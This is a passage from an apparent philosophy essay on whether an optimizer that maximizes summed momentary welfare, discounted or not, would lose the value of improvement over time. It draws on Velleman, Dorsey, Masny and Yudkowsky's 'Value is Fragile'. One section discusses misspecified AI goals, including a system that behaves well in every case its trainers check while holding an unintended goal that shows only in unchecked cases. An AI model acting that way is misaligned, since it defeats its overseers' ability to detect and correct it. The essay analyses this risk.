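# Maximizing momentary welfare and the value of change over time

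## Momentary welfare, the course of a life, and what an optimizer maximizes

Philosophers who write about well-being ask both how well things are going for a person at a given time and how well her life goes as a whole. Some think the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. Others think that order counts too, so that a life which starts badly and ends well is better than a life with the same good and bad times in reverse. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, traces the wider dispute to G. E. Moore, who warned in 1903 against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts.

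For most of its history, the debate over whether the order of moments matters was about how to judge human lives. It becomes practical when people consider powerful machines that pursue a goal, because someone has to specify that goal. If the goal includes only how good each moment is, the machine will achieve any value that lies in the order of the moments only by luck, if at all.

### Momentary welfare and trajectory value

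Momentary welfare is how well things are going for someone at one time, apart from what comes before and after. Researchers can approximate it by asking people how they feel at random moments. Narayanan, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Daily time-use compositions of physical behaviours*, studied 211 adults in Auckland whose phones prompted them three times a day for a week with questions including "How happy do you feel right now?", answered from 0 to 10. The researchers also asked them once how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. The averages were close, 7.05 for happiness and 7.28 for life satisfaction, but people who spent a larger share of their time sitting reported less happiness in the moment, while the study found no such link for life satisfaction.

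Neither number measures quite what philosophers are interested in. Happiness is only one candidate for what makes a moment good (health, friendship and achievement are others), and people still give a satisfaction rating at one moment, in one mood. But the study does illustrate the difference between asking people about the present and asking them about their lives as a whole.

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, doubts that well-being is additive. Well-being is additive if the value of any stretch of a life equals the sum of the momentary well-being in it. This would be true even if someone judged the value of the whole life first and then divided it among the moments, as long as the two figures had to match.

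If he is right, something besides the amount of good in its moments makes a life better or worse. Trajectory value is value of this kind, because it depends on the order, direction or connection of moments and not only on how good each one is. A football season is a rough analogy. A team that loses all autumn and wins all spring can finish with the same points as a team that did the opposite, but many supporters would still say that one of them had the better season.

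### Objectives, optimizers and states

Suppose a self-driving car is told to reach the airport in as few minutes as possible. Its objective, the rule that scores outcomes, gives higher scores to trips that take fewer minutes. The car is an optimizer, a system that searches for and carries out the course of action that scores highest on its objective. The state is everything about the world at one time step that the objective and the optimizer take into account, here the car's position, the traffic and the time. The car will take the motorway even if the coast road is far more beautiful and only one minute longer, because beauty does not affect the score.

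Counting the minutes of a drive is a momentary objective, meaning one that scores each state separately and adds up the scores over time. A minute in traffic counts as one minute whatever came before it. But a passenger might hate driving down the same road twice. An objective that penalizes repeats is path-dependent, meaning that its score depends on the history of states and not only on each state by itself, because whether a stretch of road is a repeat depends on where the car has already been. A school prize for the most improved pupil is also path-dependent, because choosing the winner requires earlier marks as well as this term's.

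The usual mathematics for this comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns how to act to collect a numerical reward. In the standard set-up, as Murphy (2024) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent is in some state and picks an action using a rule called a policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most of the literature assumes a Markov reward, which depends at each step only on the current state and action, or on those plus the next state. This is slightly broader than a momentary objective, because a reward that depends on both the current state and the next one can reflect a rise between them. On its own, it cannot reflect the shape of a longer sequence.

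Sometimes the help is necessary. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that must shear a sheep to get wool. A single frame may not show whether the agent has sheared the sheep, so the builders of one such system based the reward on the last several frames.

One can always enlarge the state to include the past. If the car keeps a list of the roads it has driven, whether a road is a repeat becomes a fact about the present state, and a penalty for repeats can be computed from that state alone. Whether an objective is momentary or path-dependent therefore depends on what the state includes. But an optimizer can remember the past without giving it any weight. The car could keep its list and still be scored only on minutes. For the same reason, an objective that only adds up momentary welfare ignores the order of the moments, however much the optimizer remembers.

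The reward hypothesis, an influential conjecture, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) tests this by starting from preferences between whole histories. If those preferences meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, some reward fits them, but computing it may require remembering the entire history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience, requires a further condition on the preferences. An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), had already shown that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Scoring by the moment therefore restricts which goals can be expressed, although it remains open whether this excludes anything of value.

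### One life in two directions

*It's Not the Slope that Matters*, by Hersch and Weltman, compares two lives with five stages each. In the first, momentary welfare is 2 in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. The second is the same life backwards, starting at 20 and ending at 2, and is illustrated by Benjamin Button, a character who is born old and grows younger. Both lives add up to 52, so an optimizer that maximizes the plain sum has no reason to prefer either and would choose between them arbitrarily.

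Many optimizers do not use the plain sum. They use discounting, which counts later scores for less than earlier ones, by a fixed factor per time step. If the scores are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discount factor is γ (a number between 0 and 1), the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a factor of 0.9 per stage, the five stages carry weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and about 0.656. The two lives now come apart:

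Rising: 2 + 4.5 + 8.1 + 10.9 + 13.1 ≈ 38.7

Falling: 20 + 13.5 + 8.1 + 3.6 + 1.3 ≈ 46.6

A discounting optimizer picks the falling life over the rising one. This doesn't depend on the discount factor γ being 0.9. The rising life's score minus the falling life's is −18(1 − γ⁴) − 10γ(1 − γ²), which is negative for every γ below 1 and zero at γ = 1.

Discounting favors early welfare, regardless of whether a life gets better or worse. In this pair, the falling life has more welfare early on, so the optimizer ranks it higher. If the last stage of the rising life were raised from 20 to 33, the same optimizer would rank the rising life higher, because its larger total would make up for the delay.

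Murphy gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, which leaves no totals to compare, and giving early rewards more weight pushes an agent to reach its goals sooner. A discount factor can also reflect the chance that everything stops. A factor of 0.9 then means a one in ten chance, at each stage, that no further stage follows, which makes it prudent to want the good years first. But both lives above are stipulated to run to the end, so this risk gives no reason to think the falling life is better.

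The discount factor also determines how far ahead an optimizer plans, which people often confuse with whether its objective is momentary. At a factor of 0, only the first stage counts. At a factor near 1, an optimizer with a purely momentary objective can plan for centuries. It will put someone through a dull year of training if the gains in later years outweigh the loss. It can therefore produce a life that improves over time, but it assigns no extra value to the upward trend itself.

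### Flat, repeating and merely varied futures

The table adds three more lives that reach 52, as the rising and falling lives do, and keeps the discount factor at 0.9.

| Course of life | Welfare in each stage | What fills the stages | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 | Infancy through to old age | 52 | 38.7 |
| Falling | 20, 15, 10, 5, 2 | The same stages in reverse | 52 | 46.6 |
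| Flat in value, varied in content | 10.4 throughout | A new occupation each time | 52 | 42.6 |
| Flat in content | 10.4 throughout | One occupation, always the same | 52 | 42.6 |
| Repeating | 10, 11, 10, 11, 10 | Two occupations in alternation | 52 | 42.6 |

A flat future reaches some level of welfare and stays there, but life in it can still change. People could take up new arts, move to new places and make new friends for a million years, with each year exactly as good as the last. A future that is flat in content, where nothing changes at all, is much stranger. If welfare at a time depends only on the state at that time, the welfare in such a future must be flat too.

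A repeating future cycles through the same short sequence of states, and its welfare can vary within each cycle. If the rising life were repeated, its welfare would go 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and then back to 2, with no long-run improvement. Someone who says that an optimized future would stagnate might mean any of these futures, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Strict repetition would have to reset everything, including people's memories. A person who is sick of her thousandth identical afternoon is not in the state she was in on the first, because she remembers the previous 999.

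Complaints about stagnation also tend to conflate improvement with novelty. Heathwood distinguishes a claim about trajectory from a claim about variation. The claim about trajectory is that days that get progressively better make a better life than days that get progressively worse, even if the values of the days have the same sum. The claim about variation is that suitably different days make a better life than identical ones, even if the number of days and the value of each are the same. The distinction goes back at least to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who treated the good of progress and the good of variety as separate principles, as Floyd (2019) explains in *Organic Unities*. On the principle of variety, a painting together with a piece of music is better than two paintings of the same worth, even though nothing in that comparison gets better over time.

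Improvement and novelty can each exist without the other. A pianist who plays the same sonata every morning, a little better each time, improves with hardly any novelty. If a traveller sees a new city every week and each is as pleasant as the last, there is novelty but no improvement. Both goods depend on how moments relate to one another, so an objective that scores each moment alone doesn't directly reward either. Adding a bonus for novelty would not remedy a lack of progress, because an optimizer could get the bonus without making anything better.

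The examples so far mostly concern a single life, but the worry about powerful optimizers concerns whole histories, in which different people live through different stages. A civilization's welfare could rise for a thousand years without any one person's life getting better as it goes on. Brentano's principle of progress, as Floyd states it, compares situations in general, so it applies to histories as well as lives. Views based on the story of a particular person's life are harder to apply to histories.

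### The question and four answers

Suppose a very capable optimizer controls a long future and maximizes the sum of momentary welfare, discounted or not. Improvement over time counts for nothing in itself in this sum. Does the sum therefore leave out something of real value, and would maximizing it lead the optimizer to settle on one good state, or one short cycle of good states, and maintain it for as long as possible?

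One position is that maximizing the sum of momentary welfare loses something important, because improvement has a value of its own that the sum leaves out. A second is that nothing is lost, because a future is exactly as good as its moments taken together. A third is that momentary welfare already includes progress, since learning, hoping and succeeding are part of how well things go for people at the time. A fourth proposes designing the objective to score whole histories, so that the score can directly include any value in the order of their moments.

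## The case that such an optimizer would leave out something important

The position that maximizing momentary welfare loses something important depends on five claims:

1. Some of the value of a life or a history lies only in how its moments relate to one another over time.
2. A momentary objective gives that value no weight.
3. A strong optimizer gives up whatever has no weight in its objective when doing so raises the score.
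4. The highest-scoring future is flat or repeating, so the optimizer brings about a future of that kind.
5. Much of what would have made the future worth having is then gone.

Claims 1 and 5 are about what is valuable, and claims 3 and 4 predict how a machine would behave. Claim 2 is nearly true by definition, since a momentary objective scores each state separately. Someone could accept most of these claims and still reject the conclusion. For instance, they might agree that improvement is good in itself but think it a small good, so that a future of great but unchanging happiness would lose very little.

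### Why the order of moments might matter

Velleman's main example in *Well-Being and Time* is a pair of lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, passes through setbacks in early adulthood, and arrives at success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so total momentary welfare is the same in both. Velleman thinks most people would still call the first life better.

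Velleman claims only that preferring the improving life is reasonable, so he doesn't need everyone to share the preference. Even this claim conflicts with additivity, because if well-being were additive, the preference would be a plain mistake, like thinking that a column of figures has a larger total when read from the bottom up.

He also appeals to how people read biographies. If well-being were additive, a happy childhood would raise the lowest total a life could end with, and a wretched one would lower the highest. Readers of the first few chapters can usually tell how well the child was doing, but they don't conclude that those years have limited how good or bad the whole life can be. This argument seems weaker than the first, because someone who thinks well-being is additive can accept that childhood sets these limits, since good years add the same amount whatever comes later.

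Michael Slote suggested that good things count for more when they come late in life, but Velleman thinks timing alone isn't what matters. Suppose a politician knows only that he will have ten years of success, and must choose whether to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. He would start to care if he learned that the late success came at the end of a slow climb, or that the early success came just before a collapse.

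The value of a rise in welfare can depend on how it comes about. If a politician toils for years, then wins the lottery and retires, his welfare may rise as much as it would have after an election victory, but his toil turns out to have been pointless. Velleman makes a similar point about learning from misfortune. If only the sum of momentary welfare mattered, a person encouraged to learn from a tragedy could reasonably answer that she would rather learn as much from a book.

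Velleman's best-known case compares two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and you immediately remarry happily. In the other, the ten unhappy years lead to happiness with the same partner as the relationship matures. Day by day, you are equally well off in both. Velleman supposes that you regard the bad decade as a dead loss in the first life and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. He thinks the second life is better because its bad years contributed to your later happiness. But if the failed marriage in the first life taught you what made the next one work, he would count that as better than having learned nothing.

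The divorce might seem worse only because the divorced person wanted her first marriage to succeed and didn't get what she wanted. Velleman removes this difference by supposing that she also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with someone else. Each ending then satisfies one old desire and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the ending in which the effort pays off. He cannot as easily remove the suspicion that the days in the two lives are not equally good. People who regard a decade as wasted tend to feel regret, which lowers momentary welfare on any account of it.

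Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, tries to address suspicions of this sort directly. He compares O. J. Simpson, the football star who ended up in prison, with an invented person whose life runs in the opposite direction, from a childhood amid gang violence and a prison sentence to fame as a coach and broadcaster. Dorsey stipulates that Simpson never suffers from the thought that he was once better off, and that neither person has any desire about the overall direction of their life. It still seems to him that the coach's life has something good that Simpson's lacks. Simpson is a poor test case, since most readers have views about whether he killed two people, but the same stipulations could be applied to anyone. Dorsey nonetheless thinks the best explanation of why shape matters is compatible with adding up the value of moments.

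### What exactly has the value

Velleman argues that two people could have the same welfare at every age and still have lives of different value, if one person's later good fortune redeemed her earlier suffering and the other's did not. If he is right, the value of a life cannot be calculated from levels of welfare alone, even by a formula that accounts for their order.

An objective that accounted for how events in a life relate to each other would be very hard to write. The two marriages in Velleman's example have the same sequence of good and bad years, so a system that tracked the whole sequence would still score them equally. It would also need information about what happened and whether the later events built on the earlier ones. Velleman also thinks that no amount of happiness elsewhere in a life can make up for certain bad turns. If he is right, subtracting a fixed penalty for them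 wouldn't work, because enough pleasant moments would always outweigh it.

Other philosophers think that improvement in welfare is valuable whether or not it is part of a story. In *The Narrative Calculus*, Kauppinen (2014) describes the most common form of this view, which he finds in Kamm's *Rescuing Ivan Ilych* (2003). On this view, going from low welfare to high is better than the reverse, and the improvement is itself a good in addition to the good in each moment. An objective could capture this from the welfare levels alone, as long as it tracked their order.

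Joshua Glasgow, whom Kauppinen discusses, argues that gains are good in themselves and losses bad. In his words, "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be". He asks us to imagine two years. In one, you begin unemployed and lonely and end up in love and happily employed. In the other, the reverse happens. Love and work come and go by sheer luck, so neither year contains any achievement or failure that the other lacks. The year that improves still seems preferable, and Glasgow attributes this to the value of the changes themselves.

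This sounds like the easiest of the views to turn into an objective, since one could add a bonus for each gain and subtract a penalty for each loss. In the simplest version, the bonus is a fixed multiple k of every change in welfare w:

k(w₁ − w₀) + k(w₂ − w₁) + … + k(wₙ − wₙ₋₁) = k(wₙ − w₀)

If each change in welfare earns a bonus of k times its size, the intermediate levels cancel when the bonuses are added, and the total depends only on the first and last levels. A life that climbs through 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 earns a bonus of 18k. A life that jumps from 2 to 20 at the second stage and stays there earns the same bonus and contains far more welfare.

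The result is awkward for the argument that a flat future loses something. Suppose an optimizer raised everyone to the highest possible level of welfare within ten years and kept them there for a million more. On this simple version, history as a whole would include every possible gain, and a slower climb to the same level would add nothing. Giving extra weight to a steady pace would change the answer. But the claim that gains are good doesn't alone show that welfare should rise gradually when it could already be at its highest level.

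It matters whether the gains have to occur within individual lives, because people born after the first ten years would start at the top and never gain anything. Whether the flat future has lost something then depends on whose progress counts, a question that divided Brentano's school. According to his principle of progress (*bonum progressionis*), a process that goes from worse to better is preferable to one with the same goods in reverse order. Dewalque (2019), in *Brentano's Case for Optimism*, shows that Brentano regarded creation as continuing without limit, so that the world would eventually surpass any finite degree of perfection.

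Georg Katkov, a later member of the school, held that the principle "only holds for the domain of individual existence". He didn't think the good in one being could make up for the bad in another. An objective based on Brentano's wider version would track the welfare of the whole world from one age to the next, while one based on Katkov's would track each person's welfare separately. Katkov's version would give no credit for progress to a civilization in which every generation was born better off but nobody's own life improved.

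Velleman's view is also about individuals, and it excludes many of them. He thinks the order of good and bad times has no value for a cow, because a cow can care only about what is happening to it, not about sequences of events. If an optimizer filled the future with simple, contented minds like this, the order of events would not make their lives better or worse, so the objection would have to be that no beings were left for whom the order could matter.

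These views conflict, and examples that support one can count against another. Kauppinen agrees that Glasgow's uphill year is better, but he denies that the slope makes it better. He borrows a case from Dorsey in which two people spend their lives in an experience machine, a device that feeds them convincing illusions. One experiences a rising life and the other a falling life, with the same total pleasure. Kauppinen thinks the two fare equally well, and he concludes that improvement matters only when it is part of a person's real pursuit of her goals. But people who think a life of illusion is nearly worthless may just find it hard to notice a small difference between two such lives.

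Each of these views implies that some value lies in the relations between moments, so the dispute among them does not undermine that claim. But they do not all support the same objective. An objective that rewarded rising welfare would satisfy Kamm, while Velleman would object that it rewarded the lottery winner and the elected politician equally.

### Why an optimizer would give the value up

Many things survive optimization even when the objective gives them no weight. A self-driving car programmed only to save time won't take a detour to avoid beautiful roads. These things are in danger when keeping them would lower the score, even slightly.

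In an example Dorsey quotes, the philosopher Larry Temkin divides a life into five stages of twenty years, with welfare levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The reversed life, which falls from 90 to 10, has the same total of 250. If its last stage were 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and an optimizer maximizing the sum would choose this century of decline over the century of improvement.

Maximizing momentary welfare may sound harmless because people rarely face such choices. In ordinary life, people who are doing well are often learning something, building something or bringing up children, so a government that raised average happiness would probably promote a good deal of growth without intending to. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith explains why this might not continue. Two goals can be correlated across all the familiar options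 but not across unfamiliar ones. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of options, and the one that scores highest on a slightly wrong goal may be no better than a random one by the standards of the right goal. This is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

One worry is that such an optimizer would leave out the value of improvement. A very capable system might be able to produce contentment directly, without anyone needing to learn or build. If people could have reached a high level of welfare sooner, then every moment they spend below it while improving is a shortfall under a momentary objective.

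Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument isn't conclusive, and that someone has to explain when and why the two goals would lead to different outcomes. Much also depends on whether welfare has an upper limit. If it doesn't, an optimizer that maximizes welfare might keep raising it forever, and the future would improve even though improvement wasn't part of the optimizer's goal.

### The mind that lacks only boredom

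Even if the optimizer would settle into a flat or repeating future, critics still have to show that this would be a disaster and not just a disappointment. The most influential attempt is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the detail of human values, and that getting most of the detail right may not be enough.

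Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find the best experience it could and spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". It might care about love, beauty and truth as much as anyone does, but it would see no reason to vary its experiences. His other examples include a mind that cares about everything except conscious experience, and so makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He concludes that losing any one of several parts of human value would make the future worthless, though he doesn't claim this of every part.

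Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to regard its goals as a mistake and rewrite them unless it already had some other value by which they fell short. This is his reply to readers he expects to protest that no superintelligence would be so stupid, or that it would notice the mistake and correct it. He also does not think that every intelligent mind must dislike repetition. In his view, an efficient optimizer would explore only as much as it needed to, and humans crave novelty for its own sake because of the particular way we evolved.

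One strength of Yudkowsky's example, as an argument that repetition is bad in itself, is that the mind in it is never bored. Heathwood notes that critics explain the appeal of variety by its effects, since a lack of variety causes boredom, which is unpleasant. That explanation doesn't apply here, so anyone who still recoils from the mind's future must be objecting to something else.

Yudkowsky's argument about the replayed experience is not yet an argument about improvement. A mind with its boredom restored could be satisfied with a future that varied in content but never got better, and nothing in his argument counts against such a future.

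His example could be made into an argument about improvement by changing which value is missing. A mind that had every human value, including boredom, except the preference for things getting better would fill the future with new and excellent days that never led to anything better. One would then have to show that this future is worse than an improving one with the same total welfare, as Velleman, Kamm and Glasgow try to show for a single life, and also that it is enormously worse.

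The analogy looks weakest at its last step. A single experience on replay strikes many people as close to worthless, but a million years of varied and excellent days sounds like a very good future, even to someone who would have liked to see progress too. Part of the reason may be that the replayed experience lacks much besides progress. Nobody in it learns anything new, makes a fresh choice or meets a stranger. Yudkowsky mentions wanting "the Future to be something greater than the past", but as an idea that only some humans have, not as one of the parts whose loss would make everything worthless.

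It is also uncertain how fragile value is in general. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual ways of getting values slightly wrong. Omitting conscious experience from a list of values changes the list only slightly, but a future without any conscious experience would be hugely different. It doesn't follow that every small error would be as harmful. Carlsmith adds that several of his friends would be content with the best experience repeated forever, and might still be after careful thought. If so, either they are badly mistaken about what is good, or the claim that repetition destroys almost all value is true only relative to what some people care about.

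### Would anyone build such a thing?

The argument so far depends on an objective that contains only momentary welfare, and it is unclear who would write one. Builders of modern AI systems train models on enormous amounts of human writing instead of listing human values by hand. That writing is full of stories about people who grow up, learn from their mistakes and leave things better than they found them. A model trained on it can explain why a life of improvement might be better than one of decline, probably as well as most philosophy students can.

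Matthew Barnett made the general form of this objection in a 2023 post about value misspecification, the problem of writing down the wrong values. Earlier writers had thought it was very hard to state what people care about in a form a machine could use. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. If a model can do this, its builders may be able to use its judgments as the objective, with the value of growth included from the start.

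Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. A system can represent a value accurately without being motivated by it, much as a historian can explain a code of honor without wanting to live by it. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this. When a system has false beliefs about the world, its predictions fail, and those failures push its beliefs towards the truth. Nothing similar corrects its goals. A system can behave well in every case its trainers check and still have a goal they didn't intend, which shows only in cases they didn't check.

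The reply is a good one, but it is about AI systems in general and gives no particular reason to think improvement is the value that would be missing. Carlsmith also points out that much of it applies to humans, who likewise have messy motives and no outside check on where their reflection leads. If that doesn't make other people's values worthless to us, the reply needs a further argument to show that an AI's values would be.

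Trajectory value raises a more specific problem, even if a model's judgments are excellent and the optimizer follows them faithfully. The problem depends on what the builders ask the model to judge. Suppose they ask it every day to rate how well everyone is doing, from 0 to 10, and tell the optimizer to maximize the sum of the ratings. The model may have learned a lot about redemption and growth, but each rating concerns one day, and the sum would be the same if the days came in any other order. To use what the model has learned about growth, the builders would have to show it whole histories and ask which is better.

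## The case that nothing is lost: a future is as good as the sum of its moments

Builders who ask a model to rate each day, but never to compare whole histories, leave something out only if the order of the days matters. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, usually say it doesn't, and some other philosophers agree. On this view, the daily ratings already capture everything of value, and maximizing their sum is the right goal for an optimizer.

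The additive view, as Brown calls it in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, holds that a life is as good as the sum of its moments. The version for histories adds up the moments of everyone who ever lives. Both rely on temporal neutrality, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick put as "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". A toothache in March is as bad as the same toothache in June, and if three months make no difference, it is hard to see why a thousand years should.

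Given neutrality, the case for a flat future is that it can have the highest total welfare. Suppose welfare cannot rise above 100 and the future will last a thousand years. The total can be at most 100,000, and only if every year is at 100. A steady climb from 50 to 100 over the same period adds up to about 75,000. People in the early centuries of the climb have worse lives than they would in the flat future, and anyone who prefers the climb has to think that those worse lives help to make history better.

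In *The Shape of History*, Masny raises a sharper version of this worry. If an upward pattern were good in itself, someone could create one just by making early generations worse off. History would then be better in one respect, although nobody gained. Masny finds that very hard to believe, and most people who imagine being in one of the early generations probably will too.

### Explaining the preference for a rising life

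Defenders of the additive view still have to explain why many people who hear about Velleman's two lives prefer the one that improves. The hedonist Fred Feldman thinks they are confused. They may be mixing up the pleasure of contemplating a life with the pleasure of living it, or what is good for the world with what is good for the person.

*It's Not the Slope that Matters* gives a more charitable account of people who prefer the rising life. Hersch and Weltman think these people are responding to real goods that often come with an upward slope, and are wrong only in crediting the slope itself. In their test case, Forwards Button has welfare of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20, in that order, and Backwards Button has the same levels in reverse.

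The first consideration is hope. At any age it makes sense to want the better of the futures open to you, and Forwards Button always has better years ahead. But suppose that after the third stage, Backwards Button gets what Forwards Button would have got. His life now runs 20, 15, 10, 15, 20. It adds up to 80 instead of 52 and is plainly better than continuing to decline, though it ends no higher than it began. Or suppose his only alternative to decline is to stay at 10. He should take it, for a total of 65, even though his welfare never rises. In both cases he gets what he had reason to hope for, though his life doesn't slope upward overall.

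People also prefer bad things to be in the past, and many would rather have had a worse pain yesterday than face a lesser one tomorrow. Hersch and Weltman compare this to ignoring the price of a theater ticket you have already bought. In a rising life the worst is always in the past, but the same is true of a life with some terrible early years followed by decades that merely go up and down.

Memory works in a similar way. A man whose best years are recent may enjoy thinking about them, and that enjoyment counts towards his welfare at the time he has it. If two lives differ only in this enjoyment, their total welfare differs too.

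The last explanation is that people want as good a life as they can get. Imagine that the two Buttons can trade places after the third stage, when both are at 10:

Falling, then rising: 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 80

No trade: 52 for each

Rising, then falling: 2 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 24

At every stage, a person gains welfare by trading into the rising course and never by trading out of it. This does not show that the rising course is the better life, because the two courses have equal total welfare if nobody trades.

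These explanations are simpler than Kamm's or Glasgow's, since they don't require slopes or gains to be good in themselves. Hersch and Weltman add, against Glasgow, that failing to gain something can be as regrettable as losing it. Someone who misses out on her dream job may be bitterly disappointed even if her life goes on improving in other ways. Forwards Button starts without the good things that Backwards Button starts with, and over his life he misses exactly as much as Backwards Button loses over his.

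They also imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. If you are happy now, accepting would flatten the upward slope of your life, but it would be strange to refuse for that reason. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the genie also raises your total happiness. Glasgow can say that the extra happiness outweighs the lost slope, and he suggests that the value of a slope may always be smaller than the difference in welfare between its two ends. A fairer test would be a genie who offered to rearrange your past years without improving any of them. People would probably divide over that offer much as they do over the original pair of lives.

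The three explanations also work best for someone living through a life, and nobody lives through ten thousand years of history. Masny asks whether a god should create a history that improves or one that declines, if both contain the same people with the same welfare at different times. The god has no bad years of its own to leave behind, but many people still think it should create the history that improves.

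Suppose a storyteller describes Button's career, friendships and setbacks, but can't remember which way he aged. Hersch and Weltman think you could still form a fair idea, from outside, of how good his life was. The two sides disagree about whether you should revise that idea when you learn the direction. In Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", the narrator sees her life all at once and, because of the good that comes first, embraces a future she knows will end in tragedy. Her attitude is at least intelligible, which is some evidence that caring about order is optional. Hersch and Weltman target only the claim that rising lives are better because they rise. Velleman's view about the connections between events needs a separate reply.

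### Wine, weekends and tastier food

Dorsey thinks the shape of a life can matter, but he gives some of the best examples of improvement over time that doesn't matter. One resembles the experience-machine case that Kauppinen borrows from him, but without the illusions. Machines give two people nothing but bare sensory pleasure all their lives, slowly raising it for one and lowering it for the other. Dorsey asks how it could matter when they have the pleasure.

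Dorsey also gives more everyday examples. In one, two very successful people drink one glass of wine a week, and one of them enjoys it slightly more each year while the other enjoys it slightly less. In another, one weekend starts with a wonderful Friday watching football and continues with a two-day hangover, while a second weekend starts with the hangover and ends with the football. Dorsey thinks neither weekend is better, but the second should be better if an upward slope is good in itself.

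Someone who thinks a rise in welfare adds value could answer that a weekend or a glass of wine is too small for anyone to notice the difference. That answer is less convincing for the machines, where the rise lasts a lifetime and is all that happens in it.

Masny applies the same objection to whole histories. He imagines two histories whose art, science, languages and traditions are equally rich and stay stable throughout. In one, fruit and vegetables start out bland and slowly get tastier over the millennia, and in the other they slowly lose their flavor. Food is a large part of life, so the difference between early and late generations could be considerable. Masny still thinks the two histories are equally good.

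Masny also considers a world he takes from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation, like mayflies, dies without trace before the next one hatches. If life there gets better only because storms and earthquakes become rarer, Masny again thinks it makes no difference whether the lucky generations come first or last, because no generation has built on the work of another.

These cases count against the claim that improvement is always good in itself, and so against Brentano's principle of progress in its general form. Someone could restrict the principle to goods other than pleasure, and to generations that affect one another. Masny complains that such restrictions are ad hoc. That is a reason to want them explained, but it doesn't show that the restricted principle is false.

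Dorsey thinks a rising life is often, but not always, a sign of something else that is good, such as success in a long project. Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, while the football player John Riggins peaked at 33. Dorsey sees no reason to rank McKeon's life higher for peaking late, though these cases don't show that order never matters.

In Masny's own account, it is bad in itself when people destroy or neglect valuable parts of their culture, such as its languages, artworks or relations of equality. Improvement is usually better than decline because declining histories usually contain more of this destruction and neglect.

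His account doesn't value improvement for its own sake, so a flat future would be no worse for being flat if it preserved everything worth preserving. But he is suspicious of long plateaus, because keeping up a practice like medicine or painting normally leads to new cures and new paintings. If nothing has improved for many generations, people have probably let some practice decline. He also rejects the view that only the sum of welfare counts. He allows that a history with enough destruction can be worse than another, even if everyone in it is better off.

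So at most, some improvements matter. If an optimizer raised everyone's enjoyment of food straight to its highest level, few people would miss the improvement it skipped. But if it also ended cooking because it could supply the taste directly, Dorsey and Masny would both have grounds to object.

### The renewable cup of tea

The additive view implies that repetition does not in itself make a future worse. A day exactly as good as the one before adds just as much value, whether it is the second such day or the millionth.

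This may be easier to accept than it sounds. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if superintelligent machines made human labor unnecessary. One worry is that they would run out of interesting things, since a person might get everything she could out of Shakespeare in a few decades. But in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom points out that the enjoyment of a nice cup of tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one you drank a century earlier.

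The example works because nobody expects drinking tea to achieve anything further. A critic who thinks the later cup is worth less has to explain what is wrong with it when it tastes as good as ever. But this is an easy case for the view, because the tea drinker presumably has friends, books and a garden, and has spent two centuries doing other things between cups. Without the rest of her life, she begins to look like the mind in Yudkowsky's essay, which replays its best experience forever.

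A consistent hedonist would defend that life too. If only pleasure and pain matter, an hour that feels just as good as the last is worth just as much. A being that never gets bored doesn't suffer from the repetition, and if it doesn't remember the earlier hours, it can't even notice it.

Bostrom also asks people not to dismiss endless bliss too quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's account of his argument, the idea repels us because we compare it with drugs and pornography, which are tawdry substitutes for what a perfected technology could offer. But when Bostrom describes a life that can no longer develop, he compares it to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing within fixed limits. This comparison addresses the fear that a life without growth would be monotonous, but it isn't a defense of strict repetition.

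### Haydn and the oyster

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp, reproduced in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*, an angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. The soul can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. Or it can be an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul picks Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

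If welfare simply adds up, the soul should choose the oyster's life once the angel makes it long enough. Suppose each year of Haydn's life is worth 100 and each year of the oyster's is worth 0.1. Haydn's 77 years total 7,700, and the oyster's life surpasses that total after 77,000 years. Making the oyster's pleasure weaker only postpones this. Most people would still rather be Haydn, however many years the angel adds.

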